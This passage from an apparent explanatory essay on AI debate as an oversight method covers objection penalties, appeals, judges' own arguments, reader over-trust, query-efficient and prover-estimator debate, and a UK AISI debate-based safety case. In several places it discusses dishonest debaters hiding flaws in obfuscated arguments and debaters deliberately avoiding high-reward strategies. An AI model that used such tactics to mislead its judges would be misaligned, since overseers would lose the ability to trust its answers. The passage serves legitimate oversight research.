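A small penalty for each objection would also discourage padding. Barnes and Christiano used such penalties to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever. If a win earns 1 point and each objection loses 0.05, twenty objections cancel out a win. Bob would then raise an objection only if it improved his chance of winning by more than five percentage points. But an honest critic facing a stubborn judge would make the same calculation and might keep quiet about a real error. Returning the points when the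 judge accepts an objection would help, and Bob still couldn't gain from the number of objections alone.

### Arguments that neither debater could answer

In the piano debate, the judge saved Alice's answer with its own reply, R3, that the victim is the living man who asked for the promise. If Bob had been able to respond, he might have said that this would make the father a victim years before the sale, while Anna was still keeping her promise. That consequence sounds odd, and the judge may never have considered it.

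This risk appeared in the programming study, where judges who rejected correct solutions had usually relied on a mistaken derivation of their own. Labelling R3 as the judge's reply warns the reader but does not test the argument.

The best fix is for the judge to send both debaters any new argument of its own that affects its answer before it publishes the verdict. Each debater could make one short reply, only about that argument, and the judge would then keep, revise or drop the argument. The extra round is needed only when the judge's own argument affects its answer, so most debates would be no longer than before.

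The same procedure would work for a verdict that adopts neither side's answer. If the judge wants to conclude that Anna wrongs her brother, Bob should be able to argue that the brother gave up his half freely and without conditions.

### Readers who trust the reasons too much

Fluent reasoning may lead readers to accept a wrong verdict they would have doubted had they seen only the winner's name. When an AI system advises researchers, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as a threat to address that people may perform worse because they rely too much on the system.

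In the October 2026 experiments with human judges, people who heard from a single adviser became much more confident but slightly less accurate. This evidence is indirect, because the adviser was arguing for an assigned answer and readers might treat a judge's reasons differently.

To measure the effect, researchers could show readers a mixture of right and wrong verdicts, some with reasons and some without. Suppose the judge chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time, and the readers respond like this:

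| | Winner only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Readers accept a right verdict | 80% | 90% |
| Readers accept a wrong verdict | 60% | 75% |
| Readers reach the right answer overall | 72% | 77% |

In this invented example, reasons improve the readers' overall accuracy but make them worse at catching the judge's mistakes. Readers simply agree with the judge more often, and the judge is usually right. Reporting only the last row would hide this, so the study should report acceptance of right and wrong verdicts separately.

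Putting the unresolved objections and the probability at the top of the verdict might keep readers from relying on it too much. Readers could also decide whether the strongest objection succeeds before they read the judge's reply. Both ideas need testing, since a candid list of doubts could make a judge look more trustworthy than it is.

### Letting the loser appeal

An appeal could correct many of these failures. The losing debater would name an objection that it thinks the first judge ruled on incorrectly, and a second judge would decide whether that objection succeeds.

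Suppose 15 out of 100 verdicts are wrong and the loser always appeals. Suppose also that the loser identifies the decisive mistake in 80% of the wrong verdicts, and that the second judge overturns 95% of those and upholds 95% of the right verdicts. Appeals would then correct about 11 wrong verdicts and overturn about 4 right ones, leaving about 92 right verdicts instead of 85.

Most of that gain disappears if the second judge shares the first one's weaknesses. If it recognises only half of the mistakes the loser identifies, the appeals correct 6 wrong verdicts and overturn 4 right ones. A second copy of the same model would therefore be a poor appeal judge.

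Appeals also create a regress, because the second judge has to give reasons too, and whoever loses the appeal could challenge those. If the debaters argue each time over whether the whole of the latest verdict is correct, every round produces a new text as long as the last, and there is no natural place to stop.

The regress can end if each appeal concerns a smaller question than the one before. Bob might first challenge the judge's reply to O3, then the claim that Alice made this reply in round 2, which the second judge can check by reading that round. But some disputes do not shrink. Alice and Bob could argue forever about whether a wrong needs a living victim without reaching anything the judge can look up.

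Those disputes need a limit on the number of rounds. The OpenAI experiments had one, and when the debaters reached it, the judge decided based on the last claim and objection. Such a limit ends the regress but does not make the final decision any more reliable. A penalty for each appeal would also help, since without one, a debater who expects to lose can appeal at no risk.

### Twenty questions for the judge

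Theorists have designed debate protocols in which the judge only has to answer a small question. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge needs to read, measured in queries. One query means reading one bit (a 0 or a 1) of the question or the transcript.

In the main method, Alice carries out a computation of m steps and writes down the result of each. Bob either accepts her work or points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ m queries, then reads Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it, for a total of log₂ m + 3 queries. With a trillion steps, the judge needs about 43 queries.

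No protocol can do much better. If the correct answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries, or about 20 for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to log n.

The proof uses a method similar to a legal appeal. If the judge would normally decide the debate by following a fixed procedure, Alice carries out that procedure for the judge and writes down every step, in effect drafting the verdict. Bob challenges one step, and the judge checks only that step.

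Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a second appeal of this kind gains nothing. Suppose a judge needs 20 queries and chooses each bit to read based on what it has already read. Writing out its procedure could take 2²⁰ steps, and finding one wrong step among them would take 20 queries plus the usual 3, which is more than the 20 the judge needed originally.

The theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. If his computing power is limited, he can't find it in an obfuscated argument. The theory also assumes that Alice can write down the judge's procedure, which she cannot do for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how to handle limited debaters and judges whose workings are opaque, such as language models.

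### Arguments that survive a mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments by changing Bob's job. Alice still divides her claim into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a human judges the last one.

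Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten and neither debater can find it. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Her reward depends on how far off his estimates are, so she gains very little.

This puts the burden of proof on Alice, so if her argument needs all ten claims to be true, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each. The protocol therefore works for her only if her argument is stable, meaning that small chances of error in the individual claims cannot add up to a large chance of a wrong answer. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the main answer changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how sensitive the argument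 is.

An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be correct has a ρ of 10. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the answer could be wrong up to 50% of the time. The ten-objection verdict has the same problem, and its risk of at least one error is 40% if the errors are independent.

Under this protocol, Alice loses if her argument is unstable, even if it is correct. The researchers accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. They also corrected their main theorem in 2026, after three researchers who later became co-authors found an error caused by the original definition of stability.

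*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question support her, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 do not support her. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of exposing a false claim, without knowing which claims are false. If Alice lists only 50 papers, Bob can point out that a single error would destroy her majority, and she loses at once.

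Real debates would need several levels, since Alice would support her claim about each paper with further claims. With three levels and a ρ of 4, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of reaching one at least once. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can access human judgement only by asking for answers.

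An honest Alice wins under these rules whatever Bob does, but only because the theory treats the judge's answer about the final claim as correct by definition. A judge with a random 5% error rate would make an honest Alice lose about 9 or 10 of the 190 repetitions. A dishonest Alice who is as hard to catch as possible would lose about 12. To tell the two apart, a developer would need many more repetitions or several judges for each final claim.

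### If the judge had to answer everything

These guarantees depend on the judge answering one small question instead of many. If it had to reply to all 99 claims about the papers, and each reply had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be below 1%.

The guarantee would still hold if the final small question decided the winner and the other replies were only commentary. But it would not cover the commentary, so a reader would have no special reason to trust the commentary. If the replies decided the winner, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the judge would be ruling on claims it may be unable to assess.

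A long list of claims is difficult even for the debaters. In the 2025 protocol, the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims he has to estimate at once. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the proof requires a small, fixed number of claims in each round.

One compromise is to have Alice draft a reply to every objection. Bob then challenges the reply he thinks is weakest, and the judge rules on that one. The published verdict would say who wrote each reply and which one the judge checked. Every objection would get a reply, but from an author even more partial than a scholastic master. Readers could trust the unchallenged replies only as far as they trust Bob to find mistakes, and obfuscated arguments prevent him from finding them.

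Barnes and Christiano suggest skipping the elaborate protocol when the whole argument is short enough to write out. Both debaters could write down their complete arguments, and an AI model trained to imitate a human checker could examine every step. For small disputes, this exhaustive check is probably the most sensible way to address every point.

### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of one based on debate, for an AI agent that does AI research inside a data centre with no outside connection.

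The argument makes four main claims. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies, and with those strategies the agent is wrong in only a small fraction of cases. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising once the agent is in use, and an error rate that low cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. None of the four requires the judge to give reasons. A few bad decisions do little damage in this setting, so the argument can tolerate some wrong verdicts.

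The case for relying on debate assumes that human judgements reliably reward correct answers, that the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, and that the debaters are not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward. UK AISI does not think anyone can yet make a strong case on this basis. Written verdicts could help check the first assumption, since people could read them for signs of systematic error.

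The sketch adds a stricter check for the agent's final research paper. A separately trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. As with the repeated checks on the conference schedule, this rule rejects more faulty papers but also more sound ones. If the debates are independent, a faulty paper that passes each one 30% of the time would pass ten in a row about six times in a million. If the debates tend to miss the same flaws, a faulty paper that passes the first will probably pass the other nine.
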